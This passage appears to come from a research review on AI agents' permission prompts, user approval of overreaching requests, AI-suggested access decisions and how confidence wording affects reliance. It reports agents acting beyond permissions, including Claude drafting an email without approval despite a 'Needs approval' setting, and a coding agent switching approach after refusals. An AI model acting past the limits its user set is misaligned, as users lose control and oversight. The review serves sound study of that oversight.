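| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
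| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport. The call counts as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but it takes little effort and is plausibly useful. Users are entitled to accept extra help, so approving overreach is not always a mistake. Without the airport call, approval rates for overreach fall to 32% under full review, 40% with filtering and 61% in the rules group, so the differences between the groups do not depend on that one case.

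People were most careful about the public post, whose audience is easy to picture. They were less careful about private messages, although the assistant could learn more from those than from anything else on the list. The rules group blocked 49% of the attempts to read bank transactions or private messages, counting both automatic decisions and answers to prompts. The full-review group blocked 65% and the filtered group 58%.

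People also seem to have approved things they had said they did not want. Before the simulated day, participants had answered eight questions about similar situations, such as whether an assistant should read their private messages unasked. In the rules group, 56 of the overreaching actions that came back as prompts matched a question the same person had answered with "never", and participants approved 24 of these. Some may have had good reasons to reconsider when they saw the details, and their "ask" rule left them free to do so. Still, 17 of the 35 participants made at least one such reversal during a session of about eleven minutes.

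### Why so few people chose "never"

The categories were broad, so people had a sensible reason to avoid firm rules. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user needed and the lounge pass nobody had requested. An "allow" rule would have permitted both purchases, while a "never" rule would have left the user without a ride. The few "never" rules that participants set blocked 11 necessary actions along with the 31 overreaching ones.

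The earlier answers show the same difficulty. Each category had two questions, and in 66 of the 140 cases the person answered them differently. Of those 66 cases, 53 became "ask" rules. Someone who would pay a small necessary fee automatically but never buy an optional extra cannot express both preferences in one rule about money.

Breadth doesn't explain everything, though. In 22 cases a person had answered "allow" twice or "never" twice, but the person chose the matching rule in only 11 of them and "ask" in nearly all the rest. The private information category also contained no necessary actions, so "never" would have blocked nothing necessary, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". They could not have known this in advance, and a person who expects to need an exception one day may prefer to keep the choice open.

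Software practitioners sound much firmer in surveys. Salerno and colleagues found that 58.9% would never let an agent into their email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never grant root access, the administrator role on Linux and similar systems. These respondents know more about agents than Yan's participants did, and they may well mean it. But saying "never" in a survey is easy, and Yan's participants often failed to turn a "never" into a rule or to stick to it at a prompt. The survey figures are a better guide to what worries practitioners than to what they would refuse.

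### Showing people only the suspicious requests

The filtered group tests whether people review requests better when a model removes the routine ones. Overreach made up seven of the group's ten prompts, compared with seven of 18 under full review. Research on the low-prevalence effect suggests that people should miss fewer targets when targets are that common.

Filtering brought no visible improvement. The filtered group approved 46.1% of the overreach and the full-review group 40.3%. Yan does not test this difference, because the statistical models compare the rules group with each of the others but not the filtered group with the full-review group. Judging by the width of the intervals Yan reports, the true difference could be anything from about 6 points in favour of filtering to 17 points against it. The result rules out a large benefit from filtering in this setting, but it does not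 show that filtering made people careless.

Filtering still saved work. The group answered eight fewer prompts per person and spent about 20 seconds less on decisions, with no clear loss of protection. But that conclusion depends on a model that passed every case of overreach on to the user. A classifier in real use, such as Anthropic's, misses some overreach, so users would not see a prompt for those actions.

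The instructions may also have weakened the effect. Yan told the filtered group that the assistant would ask about actions it was "unsure about", which sounds like a routine check. The model had in fact picked out actions that nobody had requested. Participants might have refused more often if they had read this in the prompt.

This result is relevant to Claude Code's practice of returning to manual prompts after its classifier blocks several actions. A higher share of harmful requests may not be enough to make people stricter, particularly if they don't know it has risen.

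### Feeling in control

After the session, participants rated how much in control they had felt, how well they had understood each decision, and three other aspects of the experience. All three groups reported high control, and none of the rules group's ratings differed reliably from those of the other two groups. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, a designer who relied on the ratings would not have known that the rules group let through about 50% more overreach than the full-review group.

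Feeling in control can lead people to take more risks with their privacy. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein asked 132 students to answer personal questions for what they believed was a new campus networking site. Some students were told that the site would certainly publish their profile. Others were told that it would publish a random half of the profiles, which gave them less control over publication but also halved the chance that anyone would see their answers. Students in the second group answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, while those who were certain of publication answered 80.8%.

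A second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if teaching staff could also read the site. Staff access made much less difference when publication was certain. Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that control over releasing information draws attention away from who will see it and what they will do with it.

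In Yan's experiment, the rules group did not report feeling more in control than the others, so the ratings don't support the same explanation here, that setting rules made people feel safer and so approve more. But one questionnaire item at the end of a session is a crude measure, and it may have missed a feeling people had while choosing.

### Late recruits, pretend money and a single author

The most serious doubt about the experiment concerns how people were assigned to the rules group. Yan at first assigned people to the three arrangements at random, but then recruited more for the rules group alone because it was too small. Only 16 of its 35 members were randomly assigned. The late recruits did not produce the result, because the differences are slightly larger when only those 16 are compared with the other two groups. They blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people using full review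 (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than people using filtering (4.4 to 33.5).

The small size of the original group is harder to dismiss. If participants were equally likely to be assigned to each arrangement, a split as uneven as 34, 44 and 16 would occur only about twice in a thousand tries, and Yan does not explain it. The odds may have been unequal, which would not be a problem. Or more people may have quit at the extra step of setting rules, and those who stayed could have been unusually willing to go along with whatever the study asked, including the assistant's requests.

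The bank account and messages were fictional, and the $25 for the lounge pass was pretend money. This probably raised approval in every group, so the 40% under full review is a poor guide to how people treat their own accounts. It is a smaller problem for comparisons between groups, because the stakes were pretend for all of them. But real stakes might have helped the rules group more than the others, if people think harder about a rule for their own messages.

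Yan worked alone, with no employer or institution behind the study, and had no access to an ethics board, so the experiment had no formal ethics review. Participants gave consent and the assistant touched no real accounts, so the risk to them was low. The bigger concern for the findings is that one person decided which actions counted as overreach, with no co-authors to challenge the design. The preregistration and the release of participants' anonymised records partly make up for this, since others can rerun the analysis.

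### The same three choices in real products

Commercial agents offer similar options. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five of them in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot had three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that needed permission, and users could not approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking.

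"Ask" was also weaker in one of these products than in the experiment. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes acted without asking for approval. For example, it created an email draft and, when Michael and Roesner asked why, answered that it had inferred permission from their request. The user could prevent this only by blocking the tool entirely. Both companies may have changed these settings since. But someone who picks the middle option to keep a decision for themselves needs the product to ask every time, and Michael and Roesner warn that agents can appear to give users control while reducing the control they actually have.

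A "never" rule also depends on the system recognising the actions it covers. Yan fixed the categories by hand for the experiment, so its "never" rules did not miss actions through misclassification, as real ones would. Yan separately built a language-model classifier that sorts software tools by their consequences. In a simulation with 120 tools, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked and stopped 4% of those they should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the failures to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

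### Rules that settle more of the decisions

Yan argues that choosing "ask" leaves the decision unmade, even though it looks like a cautious compromise, and suggests that the settings page should preview the kinds of request the assistant will make later. A person choosing "ask" for private information might then see "the assistant wants to read your messages to fill in some details" and realise that they would always refuse. Narrower rules would help people who avoid "never" because it is too broad. A limit on the amount or the recipient could let the assistant pay for the ride but still block a purchase from an unknown shop.

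Rules would also save more time in daily use than they did in the experiment. Setting all four took about 31 seconds on average, and the rules group then spent about 45 seconds less on prompts than the full-review group. The difference in total time was not statistically reliable after 18 actions, but the rules only have to be set once, so someone who uses an agent every day would soon make up the setup time.

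Deriving the rules from people's past approvals is riskier. Yan proposes that after several approvals for the same recipient, the system could offer the user a rule to confirm. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people also approve out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. One of their interviewees worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" once the requests looked alike. Asking for confirmation offers some protection, but a person who has stopped reading prompts may well accept the proposed rule without reading it. Models that predict a user's choice from earlier decisions have the same problem.

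Refusals can be just as ambiguous. Another interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had meant to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action ("don't read my password file") and ruling out a whole approach ("don't do anything that requires my password"). Yan's categories suit the broader kind of refusal because they describe consequences. A rule against accessing private information still applies when the agent switches tools, provided the classifier recognises what the new tool does.

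## When AI suggests the answer to a permission request

Some systems recommend whether to grant access, and others answer for the person. Researchers have built them for AI agents and phone apps, and Microsoft has offered one to companies that review their employees' access. A suggested answer can be right because it matches what the person would have chosen, or because it grants only what the task needs. People often grant more than the task needs, so a system that predicts their choices accurately can still grant too much access.

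### What people let an assistant share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 US adults to train an imaginary personal assistant. For tasks such as booking a flight, participants decided which personal data the assistant could share. They could choose "always share", "never share", or yes or no for that request only. In five of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data the task did not need. Every question included a warning that this might happen, and the researchers asked about privacy concerns at the start to make participants more careful.

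The researchers judged what data each task required and counted sharing anything else as over-permissioning. Only 3% of participants never over-shared. Participants over-shared the name of their online workspace in 88.9% of cases, perhaps because they weren't sure whether a tool needed it. They were much more guarded with social security numbers, which they withheld 46.3% of the time even when the task required them.

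Participants also marked which data they thought a task needed. When they wrongly marked an item as necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that many users believe an agent even when it is wrong, but these participants may have followed their own mistaken judgement. The better evidence is that participants still shared 38% of the data they had correctly marked as unneeded.

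People also gave fewer lasting permissions when the assistant made mistakes. On questions without unneeded data, 82.8% of participants chose "always share" at least once, compared with 74.4% on questions with it. The share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 78.8%. Wu and colleagues suspect that seeing mistakes made people more cautious. But only five questions contained mistakes, so participants had fewer chances to choose "always share" on them. That can't explain the greater use of "never share", though people may have been refusing only the unneeded items. To find out whether seeing a mistake reduces trust in an assistant, researchers would have to compare people's answers to the same justified request before and after they see one.

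### Predicting the next answer

Wu and colleagues then built a two-part model to predict each person's answers. The first part uses collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products that similar customers bought. It represents each user and each request as a list of numbers, which it adjusts by repeatedly averaging over the users and requests connected to them. It then multiplies the user's list and the request's list item by item and adds up the results. A high total means the user will probably grant the request.

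The second part is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini. It receives the person's age group, education, attitudes to AI and privacy, and past answers, along with the first part's most confident recommendations. It then predicts "allow" or "deny" and gives a confidence level.

The combined model matched 85.1% of 7,563 answers from 181 participants. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% when the researchers kept only its most confident predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests. With that limit, it would answer about 259 of every 1,000 requests, get about 15 of those wrong, and leave the other 741 to the user.

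Without any of a person's past answers, the model was right 66.9% of the time. Giving it the person's answers to one to four earlier questions raised this to 77.7%. Participants had allowed 69.3% of the requests in this data, so a rule of allowing every request would have been right more often than the model was without past answers. But that rule would also have allowed every request people refused, while the model allowed about 31% of those.

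The test probably also left out the hardest decisions. Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" answers, about 45% of all answers in the study. In the other 55%, people asked the assistant to check with them next time.

### How accurate predictions repeat over-granting

A prediction counts as correct when it matches the person's answer, whether or not that answer was wise. Suppose a user shares their workspace name with every tool that asks, and 100 tools ask but only ten need it. A model that has learned this habit will share the name 100 times and score 100%, though 90 of those grants violate least privilege. The user might have noticed an odd request, but they no longer see the requests once the model answers for them.

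Collaborative filtering can also spread the habit to other people, because it bases its recommendations on what similar users allowed. The language model tended to follow these recommendations even when they were wrong about the user.

The 85.1% accuracy does not show how serious this problem would be. Wu and colleagues write that, except in their analyses of over-permissioning and agent mistakes, they used only data that was necessary for the task. The model therefore seems never to have been given requests that an agent should not make. A safer design would first check whether the task needs the data, and use the prediction only to estimate whether this user would object.

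### Phone permissions and safety

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) compared AI suggestions with both people's choices and what was safe. They asked 307 smartphone users in the US and UK to write short privacy statements about what they were willing to share and when. The participants then made 14,682 decisions about whether popular apps could use their camera, contacts, location and similar resources.

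In six of the requests that came with a scenario, the app needed the permission to do what the user wanted, such as using the camera to take a picture. Six others were "sensitive", meaning that the permission had no apparent benefit or was unrelated to the app's purpose or to what it was doing. The researchers considered "deny" the right answer to all six sensitive requests, but participants allowed them 45% of the time. The apps were well known, which may have made people trust any request from them.

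The researchers first tested six language models without the privacy statements. The models agreed with the majority of participants on between 75% and 86% of the 111 requests. All six models allowed the essential requests. Their answers to the sensitive ones differed:

| Who decided | Sensitive requests refused (of 6) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 6 |
| GPT-4o and Mistral | 5 |
| Majority of participants | 4 |
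| Grok and DeepSeek | 3 |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed with the majority on only four of these six requests because they refused two that most people allowed. A developer who chose a model by how often it agreed with users would have rated them lower for these safer refusals.

Some models were swayed by plausible reasons, such as a booking app needing the user's location for a location-based service. Malacaria and Zhang (2026) similarly found, in *Structured but Fragile*, that language models rated a poor security plan much higher when it was labelled "optimal". The apps in Groschupp's study did not try to trick the models, but a malicious app could word its request to win approval.

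### Personalised suggestions

Giving a model the person's privacy statement helped only a little on average. GPT-4o's agreement with individual decisions rose from 66.5% to 70.4%, and Mistral's from 67.4% to 69.9%. The effect on individuals ranged from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33. Those who gained most tended to have strong views and act on them. Some of those who lost had made decisions that contradicted their statement, which the model followed.

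Personalising also made both models more cautious overall. The share of decisions in which GPT-4o allowed something the user refused fell from 16.4% to 10.4%. Mistral's share fell from 10.1% to 6.4% overall, but rose from 4.4% to 8.8% on sensitive requests. Groschupp and colleagues warn that a very permissive statement can lead a model to grant access it would otherwise have refused.

Personalised GPT-4o refused 86.5% of the sensitive requests, while the participants refused 55%. It matched their individual answers to these requests only 55% of the time, so it predicted their choices poorly, but its advice was good by the researchers' judgement of which answers were right. This result is based on only six requests.

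Adding eight of a person's past decisions lowered agreement by about one percentage point, whereas in Wu's study a few past answers helped a great deal. The results may differ because Groschupp's model already had a privacy statement, while Wu's started with little more than demographics and general attitudes.

### Reactions to the model's reasons

After making their own decisions, participants saw up to eight of personalised GPT-4o's decisions with its reasons, and said whether they agreed. In 611 cases, the model would have allowed what the person had refused, or the reverse:

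| Person's first answer | Model's answer | Cases | Agreed with the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deny | 326 | 59.8% |
| Allow once | Deny | 65 | 64.6% |
| Deny | Allow | 220 | 27.3% |

People agreed with the model in 48.6% of these cases, disagreed in 42.1%, and were unsure in the rest. They accepted suggestions to restrict access about twice as often as suggestions to grant it. An assistant that explains its refusals might therefore keep people from granting too much access without annoying most of them. But in 60 cases, people who had first refused access came to agree with granting it.

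These answers don't show how many people would have changed a setting, because participants did not make the decision again. The effect of the reasons is also unknown, because participants rated the decision and its reasons together, and no other group saw the model's decisions without reasons. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate correct reasoning from persuasive reasoning.

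### Microsoft's trials with IT staff

Microsoft employees have run several randomised trials of Security Copilot, an AI assistant the company sells for administrators and security staff. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) tested it with 181 freelancers, many of whom had little experience managing accounts or devices. Those with Copilot were 34.5% more accurate than those without it, and the researchers estimated a time saving of 29.8% after adjusting for accuracy.

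A later trial studied work closer to decisions about access. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) had 162 identity administrators work on the rules that determine who may sign in and under what conditions. Half of the administrators received suggested improvements from an AI agent. They scored an average of 2.66 out of 4, compared with 1.80 for those without the agent.

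Neither trial measured how often administrators follow bad advice, and Bono and colleagues list possible overreliance among the things they did not study. Participants in both trials had read-only access to the test system, so nobody changed any permissions. The agent in the second trial mostly proposed tighter protection, such as bringing new users under existing security rules, so an administrator who accepted every proposal would rarely have granted too much access.

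Microsoft planted wrong advice in a trial about suspicious emails. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts sorted reported emails into malicious and harmless. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts, including one false "malicious" and one false "harmless" for each person. These analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly called harmless, while analysts without the agent missed 17% of such attacks. Assignment was random, so this is good evidence that the false "harmless" verdicts misled people. False "malicious" verdicts had no clear effect. Analysts misjudged those emails 54% of the time with the agent and 48% without it.

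Bono concludes that analysts need not review emails the agent calls harmless, because they would mostly agree with it anyway. Microsoft sells a product that already closes those reports automatically, so his conclusion supports that product, and his own data give reason to doubt it. Analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly called harmless, whereas automatic closure would have caught none. However, they also called 14% of the emails that the agent had correctly cleared malicious.

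A suggestion to approve access resembles a "harmless" verdict because both imply that there is nothing to investigate. The phone users were much harder to persuade to grant access, but they had already given their own answer. The analysts saw the verdict before deciding, as managers usually do when software suggests an answer.

### Suggested decisions in access reviews

Many organisations periodically ask managers to confirm who should keep their access. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014), which draws on interviews about this work, lists the number of permissions and their technical complexity among the difficulties. Writing for Microsoft in *The Microsoft Entra agent for smarter access governance*, Bawa (2025) says that long lists with little context lead to "rubber-stamping".

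Microsoft's account management system, Entra, therefore suggests decisions. It can recommend removing people who have not signed in for 30 days, or whose access differs from that of their colleagues. Reviewers can click "Accept Recommendations" to follow these suggestions. According to Microsoft's *Automate access review management tasks*, a company can also have the system apply them to everyone the reviewers did not decide about, in which case a manager who ignores the review gets the same result as one who accepts every suggestion.

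Signs of inactivity can mislead. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Entra ID Access Reviews Get Machine Learning Recommendations* (2023) calls them "a blunt instrument" because guests can follow a group's discussions by email without signing in. The suggestions can also miss access that people don't need. If everyone on a team has an unnecessary permission and signs in every day, each member looks active and normal.

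In September 2025, Microsoft released a preview of its Access Review Agent, which recommended "approve" or "deny" and discussed the decision with the reviewer in a chat. A fixed scoring method produced the recommendation, and a language model wrote the explanation. The score used sign-ins, colleagues' access, employment status and, for recurring reviews, earlier decisions. A careless approval could therefore make the agent more likely to recommend approval at the next review, much as Wu's model learns from a user's past over-sharing. The agent could not review Entra's administrator roles, where an excessive grant can do the most damage.

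Microsoft announced that it would remove the preview on 27 March 2026 without a general release, citing customer feedback. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), an outside tracker, recorded the deletion of the agent's documentation a few days later.

Microsoft does not appear to have published how often reviewers accepted the agent's suggestions, although its customers could see the recommendations in their own logs. There also seems to be no public figure for rival products. One of these, described in Lumos' *Get Started with Agentic Access Reviews*, suggests "accept", "reject" or, when it needs more information, "review". ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications* advises companies to track the share of permissions that reviewers remove, but that share, like an approval rate, does not show how many wrong suggestions reviewers accept.

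### A thousand requests at 94% accuracy

Suppose a company receives 1,000 access requests, of which it should grant 900 and refuse 100. An AI tool suggests the right answer 94% of the time, and reviewers accept every suggestion. The company then makes 60 mistakes, but the harm depends on how they divide:

| Split of the 60 mistakes | Wrong grants | Wrong refusals | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong refusals | 0 | 60 | 0% |
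| One third wrong grants | 20 | 40 | 20% |
| Half wrong grants | 30 | 30 | 30% |
| All wrong grants | 60 | 0 | 60% |

The second row is close to the split in Wu's model, where about 31% of the errors were grants that the user would have refused. At that rate, 20 of every 1,000 requests give a person or program access it should not have. Reviewers who approve everything without advice would do much worse, making 100 wrong grants per 1,000 requests and being right 90% of the time.

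If reviewers caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as Bono's analysts, they would cut the 20 wrong grants to about nine, but they would also refuse about 120 of the 860 requests that the tool had correctly approved. A manager under pressure to finish the review might well decide that checking isn't worth it.

A designer can also reduce wrong grants by requiring more certainty for "allow" than for "deny". When Groschupp and colleagues set GPT-4o's confidence threshold at 100% for allowing and 50% for denying, it answered 64.3% of requests and never allowed anything the user had refused. But 30% of its answers refused something the user had allowed. They calculated these figures from existing data, so GPT-4o might still wrongly allow some new requests.

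In the company with 20 wrong grants and 40 wrong refusals, complaints might get most of the refusals fixed within days. The wrong grants would probably remain at least until the next access review, where a tool that learns from earlier decisions could recommend approving them again.

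## How confidence, wording and source change what people accept

A tool can present the same suggestion as a certainty or a guess, with a long explanation or none, and as the work of a person or a machine. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, is the study of these differences that comes closest to access decisions. Participants looked for phishing emails and network intrusions with and without a language model. They didn't change any permissions, but they did have to decide whether something was safe to let through.

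### Definite answers in two security tasks

In the phishing task, 34 people from a range of fields judged three emails alone and three with an assistant that ran on Llama 2, a small model from 2023. Half the emails were phishing. In the intrusion task, 24 cybersecurity students and researchers, none of them professional analysts, judged samples of network traffic, first alone and then with GPT-4.

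| Task | Alarms that were real, alone | With assistant | Attacks caught, alone | With assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 73% | 77% | 91% | 94% |
| Intrusion | 73% | 78% | 59% | 75% |

The share of intrusions caught improved most. Practice may explain part of this, because everyone did the intrusion task alone first. Each person also made only two or three judgements with the assistant, so chance could account for gains of this size.

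Tariq and colleagues then examined 138 exchanges from the phishing task and classified each of the assistant's answers as definite ("This is a phishing email") or not. About half were definite, and people were more likely to follow those. Definite wording multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 4.8 (regression coefficient 1.57, p = 0.026). If people followed half of the tentative answers, for example, they would follow about 83% of the definite ones.

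This does not prove that the wording persuaded anyone, because an obvious phishing email tends to get a definite answer from the assistant and also convinces the person without its help. The 138 exchanges came from only 34 people, and the two coders sometimes disagreed about how definite an answer was.

Tariq and colleagues also conclude that people accepted confident answers even when they were wrong, but they have very little data to support this. Only 9% of the assistant's phishing answers, about 12, were wrong. In three phishing cases and five intrusion cases, a participant gave up a correct judgement for the assistant's wrong one. The paper doesn't report how often participants resisted wrong advice, so it can't show whether they resisted it more than correct advice.

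Participants also kept their own wrong answer in 14 cases where the assistant was right, and Tariq and colleagues think the assistant's tentative wording was often the reason. One participant complained that its recommendations amounted to "it might be or it might not be".

Experiments that randomly vary the wording of advice can separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the case being obvious. The experiments below did this with income predictions, medical questions, trivia and similar tasks, so applying their results to security is an extrapolation.

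### What makes a confidence figure useful

Some tools could display a number with their advice, such as "90% confident". A tool is well calibrated if 90% of the advice it marks "90%" is right, and the same holds for other numbers. But good calibration alone doesn't make the number useful.

Suppose three tools each give 100 pieces of advice about permissions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

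| Tool | Confidence shown | Pieces of advice | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 98% | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| B | 62% | 50 | 31 | 19 |
| C | 99% | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| C | 90% | 50 | 31 | 19 |

The usual measure of miscalibration takes the gap between the confidence shown and the share that was right, and averages it over all the advice:

calibration error = sum over confidence levels of (share of advice at that level) × |confidence shown − share right|

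Tools A and B both have an error of zero. Tool C's error is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 28 = 14.5 percentage points.

Tool A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every piece of advice the same confidence figure, so the figure doesn't help a user decide which advice to check. A user of tool B who checks everything below 95% will check 50 pieces of advice and can find 19 of the 20 mistakes. Tool B has better discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Tool A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and tool B scores 0.78.

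Tool C also scores 0.78, because it gives its lower confidence figure to the same 50 pieces of advice. But a new user who sees "90%" will probably follow the advice. A confidence figure therefore has to be lower when the advice is wrong, and low enough for people to notice.

How confident someone should be before skipping a check depends on the harm a mistake would do. If checking a role takes 5 minutes and repairing a wrong grant takes 10 hours, skipping the check at 98% confidence loses an average of 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes, so the check is still worth doing. Skipping it saves time only above about 99.2% confidence. Most people would treat 98% as enough to skip the check, which would be right for a folder of test files, where a mistake does little harm.

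### Showing people the number

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test of showing people a model's confidence. The study asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. The workers made a prediction, received help from a statistical model and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half of them also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people. All the workers earned 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

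When people couldn't see the model's confidence, they switched to its advice about equally often whatever that confidence was. Showing them the figure made them switch much more often when it was above 80%. Below that it made little difference, although people seemed to follow the model slightly less when confidence was under 60%. Overall, showing the figure therefore increased reliance on the model. An administrator who adds confidence figures to an access tool to make staff more careful could instead lead them to accept more of its advice.

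The confidence figure did not make people's final answers more accurate, even though the researchers had confirmed that the model was well calibrated. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, compared with 75% for the model, which was more accurate than they were at every level of confidence. People who rejected a low-confidence prediction usually had no better answer of their own. When the model's confidence was very high, most people already agreed with it.

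Zhang and colleagues suggest that a confidence display would help more when the person and the model make different mistakes, which may be the case in many access decisions. An engineer who knows that a program only reads invoices has information that the AI tool may lack, and a low confidence figure could prompt the engineer to use it. The cashier in the Waterloo and Guelph experiment, who had never set up a firewall, would have been in the same position as the online workers.

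### The gap between what models know and what readers infer

Most chatbots don't display a confidence score, so people have to judge their reliability from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information about reliability is lost this way. The study used 301 participants and three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old.

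The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants, who could not see those probabilities, read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' internal confidence had a discrimination score between 0.75 and 0.78, about the same as tool B's. Participants' estimates scored about 0.6, not much better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

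In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence followed the wording closely. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

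Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were still no more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. As in Zhang's experiment, people who knew an answer was doubtful could not find a better one.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Expressed doubt did improve people's answers when they could look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were wrong on four of the eight questions. For two of the groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt:

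| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, "I'm not sure, but…" on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, "It's unclear, but…" on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The researchers placed the doubt at random, so, like tool A's constant 80%, it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. First-person doubt still raised accuracy by nearly nine percentage points. According to a follow-up analysis, accuracy rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers.

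The first-person expression of doubt seems to have prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. Searching helped because the AI was wrong half the time, while people without AI, nearly all of whom searched, were right 74% of the time. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, people who replaced its answers with the results of such searches would have done worse.

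People can often check an access change much better than by searching the web, for example by opening the list of permissions in a role, so a reminder to check could be worthwhile even when most of the advice is good. But people may stop noticing a phrase that appears at random on good advice, and eight questions are too few to show whether they would.

The evidence for choosing "I'm not sure" over "It's unclear" is weaker than Kim and colleagues' emphasis on exact wording suggests. They emphasise wording because only the group that saw the first-person phrase differed significantly from the group that saw no doubt. But the two phrases did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, the impersonal phrase had the larger effect, lowering agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, compared with 79.5% to 73.4% for the first-person phrase.

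First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system again. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 when the system did not express doubt this way. A company that sells an AI assistant therefore has a commercial reason to leave the doubt out.

Small changes in phrasing can have large effects when people have little else to go on. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer that began with each of dozens of phrases:

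| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Almost nobody in *Relying on the Unreliable* relied on "I'm not sure", while most of Kim's participants agreed with answers that began that way. The measures differ, since Kim's figures include people who would have reached the same answer without the AI. Kim's participants also read a full answer with links after the opening phrase. A chatbot that opens with doubt and then gives four confident paragraphs on how to attach an administrator role is closer to Kim's search engine. The figures in *Relying on the Unreliable* are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the order of neighbouring phrases could easily change.

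### Explanations and their length

Explanations could help people notice bad advice by giving them something to disagree with. In practice they often increase confidence without improving judgement.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered alone, then after seeing an AI's prediction, then after seeing its explanation. The prediction raised their accuracy to 49.8%. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, although participants had grown more confident during the experiment. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so most of their errors probably came from rejecting good predictions, and the explanations did not correct this problem. The reported statistics imply a sample of only about 27 people.

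In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence figure with a chart showing how much each fact about a person, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the prediction. They hoped people could tell from the chart when a prediction was doubtful. People switched to the model's prediction equally often whether its confidence was high or low, just as they did with no chart. Only nine people saw the charts, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

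Length also makes an answer more convincing. Steyvers and colleagues compared long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, with short ones of 24 to 34 words and with bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were most confident in the long explanations and least confident in the bare statements. But the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, as the discrimination score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

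An explanation may be more useful to someone who knows the subject. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI assistant was as persuasive with false claims as with true ones when students had been unsure of their answer. On the first question they discussed, which they had felt very sure about, the assistant persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students may have been able to spot bad arguments on topics they understood, or those who started with the right answer may have had better reasons to keep it.

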